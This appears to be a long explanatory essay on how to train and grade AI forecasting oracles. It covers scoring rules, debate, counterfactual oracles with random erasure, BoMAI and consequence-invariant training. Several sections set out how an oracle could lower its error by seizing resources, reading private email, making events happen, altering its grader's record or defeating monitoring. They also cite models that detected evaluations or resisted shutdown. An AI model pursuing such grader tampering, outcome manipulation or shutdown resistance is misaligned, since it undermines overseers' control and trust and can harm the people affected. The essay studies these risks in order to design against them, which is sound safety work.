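The improvement is certain but small, because consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.2. An oracle that answers 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure is consistent and has an expected total error of 1.30, while one that answers 0.3 and 0.6 breaks the rule but has an expected total error of 0.37. If an oracle were rewarded only for consistency, it could earn the maximum reward by answering 0.5 to both questions in every such pair.

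Consistency is more useful when it links a distant question to a near one. Suppose the oracle gives the reform a 40 percent chance of meeting its enrolment target within two years. It puts the chance of success at 80 percent if the reform meets the target and 30 percent if it does not. To be consistent, its overall forecast of success must be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. After two years, the designer can score the 40 percent forecast, but still can't score the 80 and 30 percent forecasts, which contain most of what the government wanted to know.

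Training on outcomes does not reliably teach these rules. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on the eventual outcomes of forecasting questions, and a companion post, *OpenForecaster*, checked the consistency of its predictions for 2025 to 2028. One measure was arbitrage, roughly the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the contradictions. On this measure, violations fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent for statements joined by "and", but rose by 46 percent for a statement and its negation. A designer who wants consistency should therefore reward it directly, alongside another signal that favours the truth.

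### Scoring against other forecasters

Peer prediction methods use another forecaster's answer in place of the missing outcome. In one version, the self-resolving market, forecasters report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and the designer scores everyone against the last report.

Honesty can be the best strategy here. Suppose the oracle believes the reform has a 0.6 chance of success. The last forecaster will see this report and one more piece of evidence, which is equally likely to raise the probability to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. The oracle expects the last report to average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Under squared error, it does best by reporting 0.6, which is what it believes.

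This argument assumes that the last forecaster is honest and takes full account of what the oracle knows. A superintelligent oracle may know much more than its peers can follow. If it has worked out that the true chance is 0.2 but expects the last forecaster to disregard this and say 0.7, it scores best by saying 0.7. It would then report what others will believe, like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described. The forecasters could also all answer 0.9 to every question and receive perfect scores.

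Using other AI systems as peers does not remove the danger, because they often make the same mistakes. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them added little. People and AI systems both repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and a peer score would have rewarded them for agreeing.

Copying is also easier than forecasting. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, every model moved its forecast towards it and none reliably beat it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received a market price. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. Rewarding an oracle for agreeing with the crowd would push it further towards repeating the price, which is no use to a questioner who can already look it up.

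### Helping a human judge

For a question such as whether a theory is right, the only remaining option may be to have a person judge the oracle's reasoning. Designers look for ways to make errors easier for that person to spot.

In a debate, two copies of the oracle argue for opposite answers, and the judge rewards the copy with the better case. If the question is whether a theory is true, one copy might cite an experiment that contradicts it, and the other would have to explain the result away. Debate gives a useful training signal if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. It fails if the judge cannot follow the decisive argument, or if both copies share a mistake that neither points out.

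A judge can instead split the question into parts. For the pension reform, these might be how many people will enrol, how much they will save and how employers will respond. Each part is easier to check than the whole, but small errors accumulate. If the judge is right about each of ten parts 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The judge may also leave out the part that matters most. Some researchers propose repeating the splitting many times, with the oracle helping on each part, to build a safer successor.

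Astral Codex Ten describes a similar method for causal questions. The forecaster lists other factors that might explain the result, such as a war or an existing recession, and makes a separate forecast for each combination. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but takes an AI little compute. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

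The best forecasting systems already split questions into smaller ones and use debates between models. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench's tournament ranking in July 2026, generates sub-questions, searches for evidence and combines the forecasts of several models. Hindustan Times reports that other developers have models from different companies debate the answer, but that nobody knows whether such techniques are decisive. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours on the bot he built, which won the Metaculus Cup and beat four well-funded startups.

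Despite these successes, a judge's verdict may still be an unsafe reward. In the contests, real events eventually corrected any wrong conclusion from a debate. For an untestable theory, the verdict would be the only grade, so training would reinforce whatever persuaded the judge.

### Comparing the oracle's choice with a random one

When a question asks the oracle to choose, a designer can grade the choice by its results. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of 100 research projects is the most promising. If it funds only the oracle's pick, it has nothing to compare the results with. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that it also fund a project drawn at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. The assessors can rely entirely on their own judgement. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a forum post that offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, has a simpler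 version, in which the oracle earns a reward if people judge after a year that its pick did better.

The random project provides a baseline, so a recession that hurts all research equally would not change the comparison. Because that project is chosen at random, the oracle also cannot arrange for its pick to face a weak competitor.

Luck still has a large effect on a single comparison. Suppose the projects' true merits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 above average. Suppose also that luck during the year changes each project's result by an amount with a standard deviation of 2. An excellent oracle picks the best project, which has an expected lead of 2.5 over a random one. The standard deviation of that lead is

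√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3,

where the 1 comes from the unknown merit of the random project and each 2 from one project's luck. The best project therefore wins about 80 percent of the time. A mediocre oracle that picks a project only 1 above average wins about 63 percent of the time.

One comparison is hardly enough to distinguish these oracles. Over 50 comparisons, the excellent oracle would win about 40 and the mediocre one about 32, and chance would typically move each total by about 3. At one comparison a year, this would take half a century, so the foundation would have to run many comparisons at once and spend half of its money on projects chosen at random.

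The two versions of the reward can also favour different projects. Suppose a typical project is worth 1. A safe project is certain to be worth 2, while a long shot has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. If the oracle earns its reward for beating a typical project, it picks the safe project, which always does. If its reward is the margin, the safe project earns 2 − 1 = 1 and the long shot earns 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 on average, so it picks the long shot. The margin is closer to what most foundations want, but it makes the signal even noisier, because most of the reward comes from rare successes.

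More comparisons average out luck but not the judges' shared preferences. If judges favour polished reports, the oracle learns to pick teams that write them. Hiding which project the oracle chose would stop the judges from favouring its pick, but not from favouring polish. Judges who decide after one year can also miss research whose value takes thirty years to appear.

### Matching the signal to the question

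A designer would usually combine several signals, because they fail in different circumstances.

| Type of question | Usable training signal | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An event within months | A proper score on the actual outcome, or on past questions | Later information leaks into past questions |
| An event decades away | Old questions put to a model trained only on old text; scores on early milestones | History gives few independent cases; the link from milestone to final result has no grade |
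| The effect of a policy, or what would have happened otherwise | Replayed simulations; separate forecasts for each combination of causes | The simulation differs from the world, or the list omits a cause |
| Whether an untestable theory is right | A human judge, aided by debate or by splitting the question | The judge rewards a persuasive error |
| Which project to fund | Comparison with a project chosen at random | Luck swamps single comparisons; judges share a bias |
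| A question that informed peers can also assess | A score against a later forecaster's report | Everyone agrees on the same error |
| Several logically related questions | A penalty for inconsistent probabilities | The answers are consistent but false |

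## Why an oracle rewarded for accuracy might seek resources and influence

Designers reward an oracle for accuracy in the hope that it will reason better, but its accuracy can also improve in other ways. More computing power lets it work through more evidence, and sensors and experiments supply evidence it would otherwise lack. Its score also rises if the world becomes easier to predict, if people ask easier questions, or if the grader becomes less strict. An oracle that plans to maximize its score therefore has a reason to seek all of these without being asked.

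An oracle's incentive to seek resources or influence would be instrumental, meaning that they matter only as a means to another goal. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) credits Omohundro with the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that generally intelligent agents are likely to seek power. Bengio and colleagues list, among the objections they must answer, that the goal of accurate prediction creates this incentive just as other goals do. An oracle may therefore not be an exception, even though its goal seems modest.

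### How influence lowers a forecasting error

Suppose someone asks an oracle whether a company will sign a contract by Friday, and a grader scores the answer by squared error. If the chance of signing is *p* and the oracle reports *p*, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The oracle can lower this error in several ways.

| What the oracle does | Its forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
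| Answers with the evidence it has | 50 percent | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Gains access to the company's email | 90 percent, for or against | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Arranges for the company to sign | 99 percent | 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 |
| Alters the grader's record to match its answer | Any | 0 |

In the first three rows, the oracle reports its probabilities honestly, as a proper scoring rule is meant to ensure, but it still has an incentive to change the probabilities themselves. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's recipe, an honest report of probability *m* earns *g*(*m*) on average. Because *g* is strictly convex, its value at any point between 0 and 1 is lower than its value at at least one of the two ends. The oracle can therefore always gain by making the event certain to happen or certain not to happen.

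The designer cannot cancel this gain with a bonus that depends only on the outcome. Such a bonus would not affect honesty, but it only adds a straight line to *g*, so the sum is still strictly convex. The bonus does affect which outcome the oracle prefers. If the reward is minus the squared error, the oracle gains equally from forcing a yes or a no. Adding a bonus of *F*² makes the reward 2*oF* − *o*². An honest report of *p* then earns *p*² on average, so the oracle gains from making the company sign and loses from preventing it. The added *F*² is irrelevant to an oracle that cannot influence the outcome.

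An incentive may still be too weak to act on. Suppose that a failed attempt to arrange the signing leads the operators to shut the oracle down and give it the maximum error of 1. If the attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the oracle's expected error is 0.01*s* + (1 − *s*), which is below 0.25 only if *s* is greater than about 76 percent. Good monitoring can therefore make honest forecasting the better plan, unless the oracle can defeat the monitoring.

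### Whether the oracle plans at all

The table assumes that the oracle compares possible actions by their effects on its error. Many accurate systems don't do this. A weather model makes smaller errors with data from more weather stations, but it doesn't act to get stations built, because it calculates a forecast from measurements without comparing possible actions, such as building a station. An oracle could work the same way on a much larger scale.

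Rewarding an oracle for accuracy does not determine whether it will seek resources and influence. Training might produce either a good method of calculation or a system that searches for ways to lower its error, and which one it produces is a question of inner alignment. Planning becomes more likely when designers let the oracle gather its own evidence, as Afifi and colleagues did when they trained a forecasting model to run searches. Such a model must choose actions for their effect on its forecast, and getting access to someone's email is another action that could improve the forecast.

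Some current language models take account of how people test and control them. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and others in which models with unfinished tasks resisted shutdown.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about oracles. A model with a task to finish already has a reason to choose actions for their effects, and staying switched on helps it finish. An oracle that produces one answer has far fewer ways to affect its grader, and the experiments do not show that it would look for them. They are more relevant to an oracle that can search the web and run code, because its designers would have trained it to plan and given it some ways to carry out its plans.

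### Whether it cares about later questions

Resources often take time to improve an oracle's accuracy. Suppose an oracle can spend today's episode acquiring a data centre. Neglecting today's question raises its error on that question from 0.25 to 1, but the data centre lowers its error on every later question from 0.25 to 0.09. The plan adds 0.75 to its error now and removes 0.16 each time afterwards, so it reduces total error only if the oracle's objective covers at least five later questions. A myopic oracle, which optimises only the reward of the present episode, would answer today's question instead.

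Myopia removes less of the incentive to seek resources and influence when episodes are long. If the oracle's episode lasts until the contract is signed or Friday passes, it has only a few days in which influence could help. If it must forecast the effect of a pension reform and its episode lasts until the result is known, it may have thirty years, which is long enough to carry out most plans.

Designers also need a way to make an oracle myopic, so that it minimizes its loss only for the current episode. Wei Dai (2019) warned in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that training might not produce such an oracle. Commenters on his post discussed whether different training methods would favour systems that plan across episodes.

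A commenter named Ofer described a simple algorithm that selects for influence over later episodes, even though each decision to keep or replace a model depends on one episode. After each episode, the algorithm keeps the model unchanged if it succeeded and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it failed. Suppose one model considers only the current question and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while another also makes later questions easier and so succeeds 99 percent of the time. The first lasts 10 episodes on average, and the second lasts 100. If random replacement produces both equally often, the algorithm spends ten times as long with the second model.

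Wei Dai replied that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, seems different. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the current episode, then adjusts the parameters to lower that loss. If a parameter controlled how much effort the oracle diverts to later questions, more diversion would raise the current loss, so training would turn the parameter down. The diversion would make a later question easier, but training on that question would take the easier situation as its starting point and would not reinforce the diversion that produced it. Ofer accepted this but maintained that his argument could apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep and copy the models that do well. He later withdrew the argument for common practical learning algorithms.

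Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, added that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing the reward of each episode. He knew of no mechanical test for this, but suggested asking whether taking actions that raise rewards in later episodes makes a system more likely to emerge from the algorithm. The answer is clearly yes for Ofer's algorithm, while ordinary algorithms have no obvious mechanism for this.

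The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was less reassured. He agreed that some methods directly reward planning across episodes, such as population-based training, which trains many models and copies the successful ones. But he thought gradient descent could also produce a system that plans this way, because a system that cares about the future in general may be simpler than one that cares only up to a boundary set by programmers. Wei Dai objected that training would keep shortening such a system's planning horizon until it was myopic. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning usually has a setting for how heavily to weigh later steps within an episode, but none for later episodes. He argued that an agent whose actions can affect later episodes would naturally generalize by applying the same setting to them.

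Wei Dai's argument is stronger for an oracle that gives a single answer in each episode, since it doesn't need to learn to value later steps. Hubinger's worry applies more to an oracle that spends many steps searching and experimenting. Even for the single-answer oracle, gradient descent corrects only behaviour that raises the loss during training. If no chance to make later questions easier arises during training, a far-sighted oracle and a myopic one give the same answers and have the same loss. They behave differently only when such a chance arises in use.

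Developers can also recreate Ofer's algorithm by accident. Suppose a company trains ten oracles by gradient descent, lets customers use all of them for a year, and keeps the one with the best forecasting record. An oracle whose answers made its customers' affairs more predictable would have an advantage. With only ten oracles this selection is weak, but it becomes stronger if the company repeats it over many generations.

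### What a myopic oracle might still do

An oracle that cares only about the current episode can still gain by interfering with its grader. In the same discussion, Alex Turner pointed out that the grader is a physical system the oracle might affect, and that making the grader hard to tamper with leaves an oracle that is "looking for ways to hurt you". Christiano replied that gradient descent would not favour tampering, and that the problem is one of inner alignment.

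Wei Dai then suggested that a well-aligned oracle would want to minimize the actual distance between its answer and the correct one, not merely the number that the grader computes. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in every episode without tampering, so training cannot distinguish them by results alone. He soon noticed that minimizing the actual distance is also unsafe, because an oracle can do so by changing what the correct answer is, as it does when it arranges for the company to sign. Designers need an oracle that minimizes the actual distance while reasoning as though it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and doubted that training would easily find one.

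Ofer raised the possibility that a myopic oracle might not know which of several identical copies it is. It could then try to bring about many copies that run in favourable conditions, for instance with the right answer already stored where they will find it, to raise the chance that it is one of them. It would need computers to run the copies, so it could have a motive to acquire resources even if it were completely indifferent to later episodes. Christiano replied that training would penalize this behaviour if it appeared there. That again leaves open what the oracle would do in situations that training never covers.

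### A sealed room that makes outside power useless

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed using the oracle's surroundings as well as its goal to make influence worthless to it. They described their algorithm as the first they knew of for a general intelligence that eventually does not seek arbitrary power, and as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. The agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards, and the episode ends when the door is opened.

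BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. It can't gain power outside the room until the door opens, and by then that episode's rewards are already fixed. Taking over a data centre or a government would therefore not increase its reward. It may still have reason to seek influence inside the room, including over the operator.

The agent must also believe that outside power is useless. It starts without true beliefs and learns a model of the world from experience. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* shows that this model approaches perfect accuracy "on-policy", meaning for actions the agent actually takes, but it may still be wrong about other actions. A model could correctly predict every conversation in the room and still contain a false rule that some untried message would earn a huge reward through events outside. The proof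 assumes, roughly, that such models need more memory than an equally accurate model that omits the outside world, so a penalty on memory eventually eliminates them.

The result holds only in the long run, so BoMAI may have dangerous beliefs early on. It also applies to an idealized agent that is defined as maximizing the reward of one episode, so it does not answer Hubinger's worry about what training a real network would produce.

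The sealed room also restricts how anyone can grade the answers. If the agent forecasts whether a company will sign a contract by Friday, the result arrives after the door has opened, when it can no longer affect the reward. The operator has to judge the forecast in the room, without knowing the outcome. BoMAI therefore has no incentive to influence the company, but it has an incentive to give answers that the operator finds convincing. This is a small problem for a mathematical proof that the operator can check, but it means that forecasts can't be graded with the proper scoring rule that made honesty the best strategy.

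### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem at an earlier point by requiring that the effects of released answers never influence training. They call this consequence-invariant training. The predictor's target is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the same fixed data as the predictor and a neutral starting point. The loss is zero only if the predictor matches this target exactly.

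Under this restriction, the loss, the rule that updates the parameters, and the choice among saved versions of the predictor may not reward or penalize a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. The company that kept the best of ten oracles after a year of use would violate the restriction, even if it trained each of them correctly.

The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. It can answer a question such as "what would happen to the share price if you announced a 70 percent chance of bankruptcy?" because its training treats the announcement as an event imposed from outside. The predictor receives no feedback on whether the result was desirable. People may later add an announcement's observed effects to the data for a new training run, like any other record.

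Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. One of their examples shows the kind of steering this symmetry can prevent. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Whatever chance of "up" the predictor announces becomes the true chance, as long as it is between 25 and 75 percent. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone does not stop the predictor from steering the number.

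A predictor steering the number towards 10 would announce a 75 percent chance of "up" whenever the number is below 10, including at −5 and at 5. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot do this, because if it announces a 75 percent chance of "up" at −5, it must announce a 75 percent chance of "down" at 5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. An imperfect predictor may also lack the symmetry altogether. The requirement applies to the training process, which must not add a preference for one future over its mirror image.

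### The safety bound and its assumptions

Even if training never rewards steering, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the main theorem limits the probability of this. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human control, and add a check that withholds answers judged too likely to contribute to it. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the check, releasing its answers raises the probability of the event by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

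The theorem then sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction in any band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C* times what it was before, and so at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

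The argument therefore depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

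The paper offers this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had a single internal bias that made it underrate this type of harm, all 10,000 errors could occur together, and *R* would be at least 10⁻⁶. With *C* at 1,000, the bound would rise to one in a thousand. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem. Its estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely with little increase in loss. The paper therefore requires training to include enough questions about harm for such a bias to raise the loss. This should help training move away from biased predictors, but it does not by itself show that they are rare at every level of loss.

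The case for a small *C* rests on consequence-invariance. Without a signal towards dangerous predictors, training could concentrate on them only if they happened to share some feature it favours for other reasons, such as internal coherence. This argument is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C* rather than deriving one, and nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could train many predictors to the same level of loss and search for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none would not prove it, because it might have missed some.

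A further condition is that even the perfectly honest target must be safe when people use it with the check over a long period. The check evaluates answers one at a time, and the acceptable risks from many answers could add up to an unacceptable one.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers from the result, including errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse of the predictor, inputs designed to fool it, and training data chosen to steer it. They also exclude agents built around the predictor and interactions between several predictors. The design does not start from an existing language model, so the theorem does not directly apply to the assistants now in use.

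Within those limits, this is the best available reply to the instrumental argument. More sensors would still make the predictor more accurate, but people, or separate code that people can inspect, would decide whether to acquire them. A critic has to explain how the predictor would come to seek sensors when training never rewarded it for doing so. Hubinger suggests one explanation, that far-sighted systems may be easier to find, and the theorem counters it only if *R* and *C* are small.

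The reply also rules out some of the training signals that designers would most like to use. Designers can still train the oracle on past questions with recorded answers and penalize inconsistent probabilities. They cannot train it on human approval, because that rewards answers for their effect on the judge. They also cannot reward the oracle when a research project it recommends does well, since the recommendation helps to cause the success. Nor can they score released forecasts against what later happened and use the scores to adjust the oracle that made them, because a forecast can affect its own outcome once people act on it. To keep training on live outcomes, designers need another way to stop the oracle's answers from influencing those outcomes.

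## Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

People who read a forecast may act on it and so change the outcome. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) describes a respected oracle that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company fails because of the forecast. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would receive full reward for this self-fulfilling prediction. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If traders hear a forecast of next week's share price, they trade on it at once, and the actual price may differ from the forecast.

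Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads, a design they call a counterfactual oracle. Its designers can still train it on real outcomes, but training therefore does not reward it for its effects on readers.

### How an episode runs

Suppose an investor asks how much profit a company will make next year.

1. The oracle writes its answer to a protected store that nobody can read.
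2. A random draw decides whether an erasure event occurs. The designer sets the probability, say 1 percent, and the oracle can neither predict the draw nor influence it.
3. If an erasure occurs, the answer stays hidden from people permanently. An automatic grader waits for the company's results, takes the profit from a source fixed in advance, scores the answer and ends the episode.
4. If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then does the investor read the answer.

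The shutdown has to happen before anyone reads the answer, because otherwise the answer could persuade the investor to interfere with the reward. The erasures make the oracle useful. If it always received zero reward, it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone or to answer well.

The grader must be able to settle the question without human help, which can make extra work for the questioner. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it has to test the treatment even when an erasure hides the answer. If it skipped the test in those cases, the grader would have nothing to compare the answer with, and the answers that people do read would be no better than guesses.

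### Why the oracle predicts the unread outcome

Let *F* be the profit and *o* the oracle's forecast, and let *S*(*F*, *o*) be a proper scoring rule. Let *I*ᴱ be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I*ᴱ × *S*(*F*, *o*).

Write P(*E*) for the probability of erasure, and read the vertical bar as "given that". The expected reward is then

E(*R*) = P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*] + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0.

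The oracle cannot change P(*E*), so it maximizes its reward by maximizing its expected score in episodes with an erasure. Because *S* is proper, it does this by reporting *o* = E(*F* | *E*), the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast.

Proper scoring also requires that the forecast not influence the outcome. Erasure ensures this, because a forecast that nobody reads cannot move investors. In symbols, E(*F* | *E*, *o*) = E(*F* | *E*) for every *o*. A prediction that would come true only if people heard it therefore has no advantage.

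The same reasoning applies to *e*, the output that would lead to the oracle's release if people read it. If they do read it, the reward is already fixed at zero. If they don't, the oracle isn't released, and the grader scores *e* as a forecast, probably a poor one.

The derivation fails if the oracle can influence the random draw. If *S* is minus the squared error, every imperfect forecast scores below zero, so the oracle would score higher if erasures never occurred. Adding a constant to make all the scores positive would instead reward it for making erasures more likely. The oracle must also be myopic, or it might use an answer that people read to increase its reward in later episodes.

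### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. It had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was the company's identity. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read them, investors and customers reacted, and each company earned 70 percent of the profit it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of its forecast.

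If the oracle announces 6 for the company with an unread profit of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A predictor scored on what happens after publication would therefore learn to forecast 7.8. Announcing 7.8 raises the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, so the predictor would raise its forecast again. It would settle on 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast is exactly right once people have read it, but 75 percent higher than what the company would have earned without it.

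The counterfactual oracle learned only from episodes with an erasure. Its squared error fell to zero on those episodes, but not on the answers that people read. If a company would earn *b* when nobody reads the answer, the trained oracle announces *b*. When people read that answer, the company earns 1.3*b*, so the squared error is (0.3*b*)² = 0.09*b*². The average of *b*² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the average squared error is 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19. For the most profitable company, the oracle announces 25 and the company earns 32.5.

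The experiment illustrates what the oracle learns to predict but does not test whether the design is safe. The network had only 26 numbers to learn and made no plans, so it could not have tried to manipulate anyone. Its remaining error comes from the design, so more training would not reduce it.

### The incentive in a causal diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyse the design with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. They prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. To act on the incentive, the system also needs a chain from its decision to that thing.

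In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the outcome determines whether the answer was right. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so one of these arrows is always missing.

| Situation | Answer → world | World → reward | Result |
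|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Present | Present | The oracle can influence the outcome and gain by it |
| No erasure | Present | Absent | The oracle can influence the outcome but gains nothing |
| Erasure | Absent | Present | The oracle would gain by influencing the outcome but cannot |

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the oracle's situation with two copies of the world, an actual one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which they never do. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world. Nobody can normally observe that world, but if the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the actual world is also one in which nobody has read the answer, and the grader can measure the outcome there.

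A missing arrow rules out an incentive only if the diagram is complete. If the answer could affect the grader directly, for instance through a software fault, the diagram would need another arrow, and the oracle could raise its reward without predicting anything.

### Online learning with a random sample

In his 2019 post, Wei Dai described the design as supervised learning, an ordinary machine learning method in which a system learns to match known correct answers, called labels. The label here is the actual outcome, which the oracle's answer must not influence. People may still see the question and even produce the label themselves, as long as they do not see the oracle's answer.

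The oracle also keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt when the world changes. Wei Dai warned that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, possibly harmfully, while it adapts.

The design differs from ordinary training in how it selects the cases to learn from. Developers usually train a system on one set of data and then use it on another, which may be newer or may lack coincidences that the system relied on. Wei Dai quotes Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which proposes solving this by choosing training cases at random from those that arise in use, after the system has responded to them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it cannot behave well only on the ones that will be graded.

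This guarantee is statistical, so it offers little protection against a single disastrous answer. If the oracle began to give harmful answers to some type of question, and the erasure probability were 1 percent, people would read 99 such answers on average before the grader received one. The grader would penalize that answer only if it were inaccurate, and a harmful answer may be accurate.

### The cost of rare erasures

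If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being erased, a million questions yield about 10,000 training cases. Mantic trained its forecasting model on roughly that many questions, but few questioners have a million to ask. A ministry that asks 200 a year would produce two training cases a year.

Designers can reduce this problem by training the oracle on past questions first and using erasures only to keep it up to date. They can also ask several questions in one episode and multiply the sum of the scores by *I*ᴱ to get the reward, so that a single erasure allows every answer in the episode to be scored. Another option is to vary the erasure probability, such as 50 percent for minor questions and 1 percent for urgent ones. The oracle would then learn mostly from minor questions, but honest forecasting remains its best strategy under any positive erasure probability that it cannot influence.

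Giving a reward of zero for every answer that is read can also slow learning. If the score is minus the squared error, zero is the highest possible reward, so the learning algorithm would treat 99 percent of the oracle's answers as perfect. It would need many more episodes to learn from the average rewards which answers were good. The 2017 experiment avoided this problem by giving the network no feedback from episodes without an erasure.

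Erasures deprive questioners of answers, some of which they may need badly. A city that loses a flood forecast will be tempted to open the protected store. If people do this in emergencies, the grader will score the oracle on answers that influenced the outcome, and the oracle will have an incentive to influence outcomes whenever it predicts an emergency.

### Erasing answers only inside the oracle's model

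*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a design in which questioners would see every answer. The oracle learns a model of the real world from its records. It then makes a copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen instead of its answer. It predicts what will happen in this copy, chooses the answer that best describes the result, and displays that answer in the real world.

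But people in the real world never see the blank screen, so the records don't show how they respond to it. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. For example, to predict a flu season in which nobody sees a flu forecast, the oracle could study months when a hospital asked only about staffing.

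But those months may be unusual. If the hospital asks about flu whenever an outbreak looks likely, the other months will have been milder, and the oracle will underestimate how bad flu gets without a forecast. Random erasures avoid this bias because the draw doesn't depend on the flu. Holtman interprets them as exploration, meaning actions a system takes to learn from the result. A designer could therefore combine the two methods, using the model for most answers and a few real erasures to check it.

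### Forecasts about a world without the forecast

In both designs, the oracle describes what would happen if nobody read its answer. This is useful for warnings because, as Holtman points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. Suppose a city asks how many people will die in a heatwave next July. The oracle answers 500, the city opens cooling centres, and 100 people die. The forecast turned out to be wrong, but the city learned from it what would happen if it did nothing.

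The world in which nobody reads the answer may still differ from the one the questioner has in mind, because people there know they asked a question and received no answer. A city that relies on the oracle might open its cooling centres as a precaution when an answer is erased. The oracle would then forecast 100 deaths, even though 500 people would die if the city did nothing, and a city that read this forecast might leave the centres closed. The problem grows as people depend more on the oracle.

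Heitzig raises a more basic objection. The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so if the questioner reads it and the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes the wrong world. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. She and her investors will read the answer, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. She wants to know her chances with those effects included.

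Someone who knows how readers react can correct the forecast. In the experiment with 26 companies, a reader who knew the 70 and 60 percent figures could calculate that an announcement of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. In practice, people rarely know the size of the reaction, but they can keep it small by showing the forecast to few readers. For some questions, such as the path of an asteroid over the next month, there is no reaction to correct for.

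### Announcing a range

The alternative is to account for readers' reactions and look for an answer that remains true once people have heard it. Heitzig worries that there may be several such answers. In his example, the startup has a 10 percent chance of success if the oracle announces 10 percent, and a 90 percent chance if it announces 90 percent. An announcement of 80 percent would also come true, though only precariously. The oracle sets the startup's chance of success by picking one of these numbers, and a capable system might learn to use such choices to bring about outcomes it prefers.

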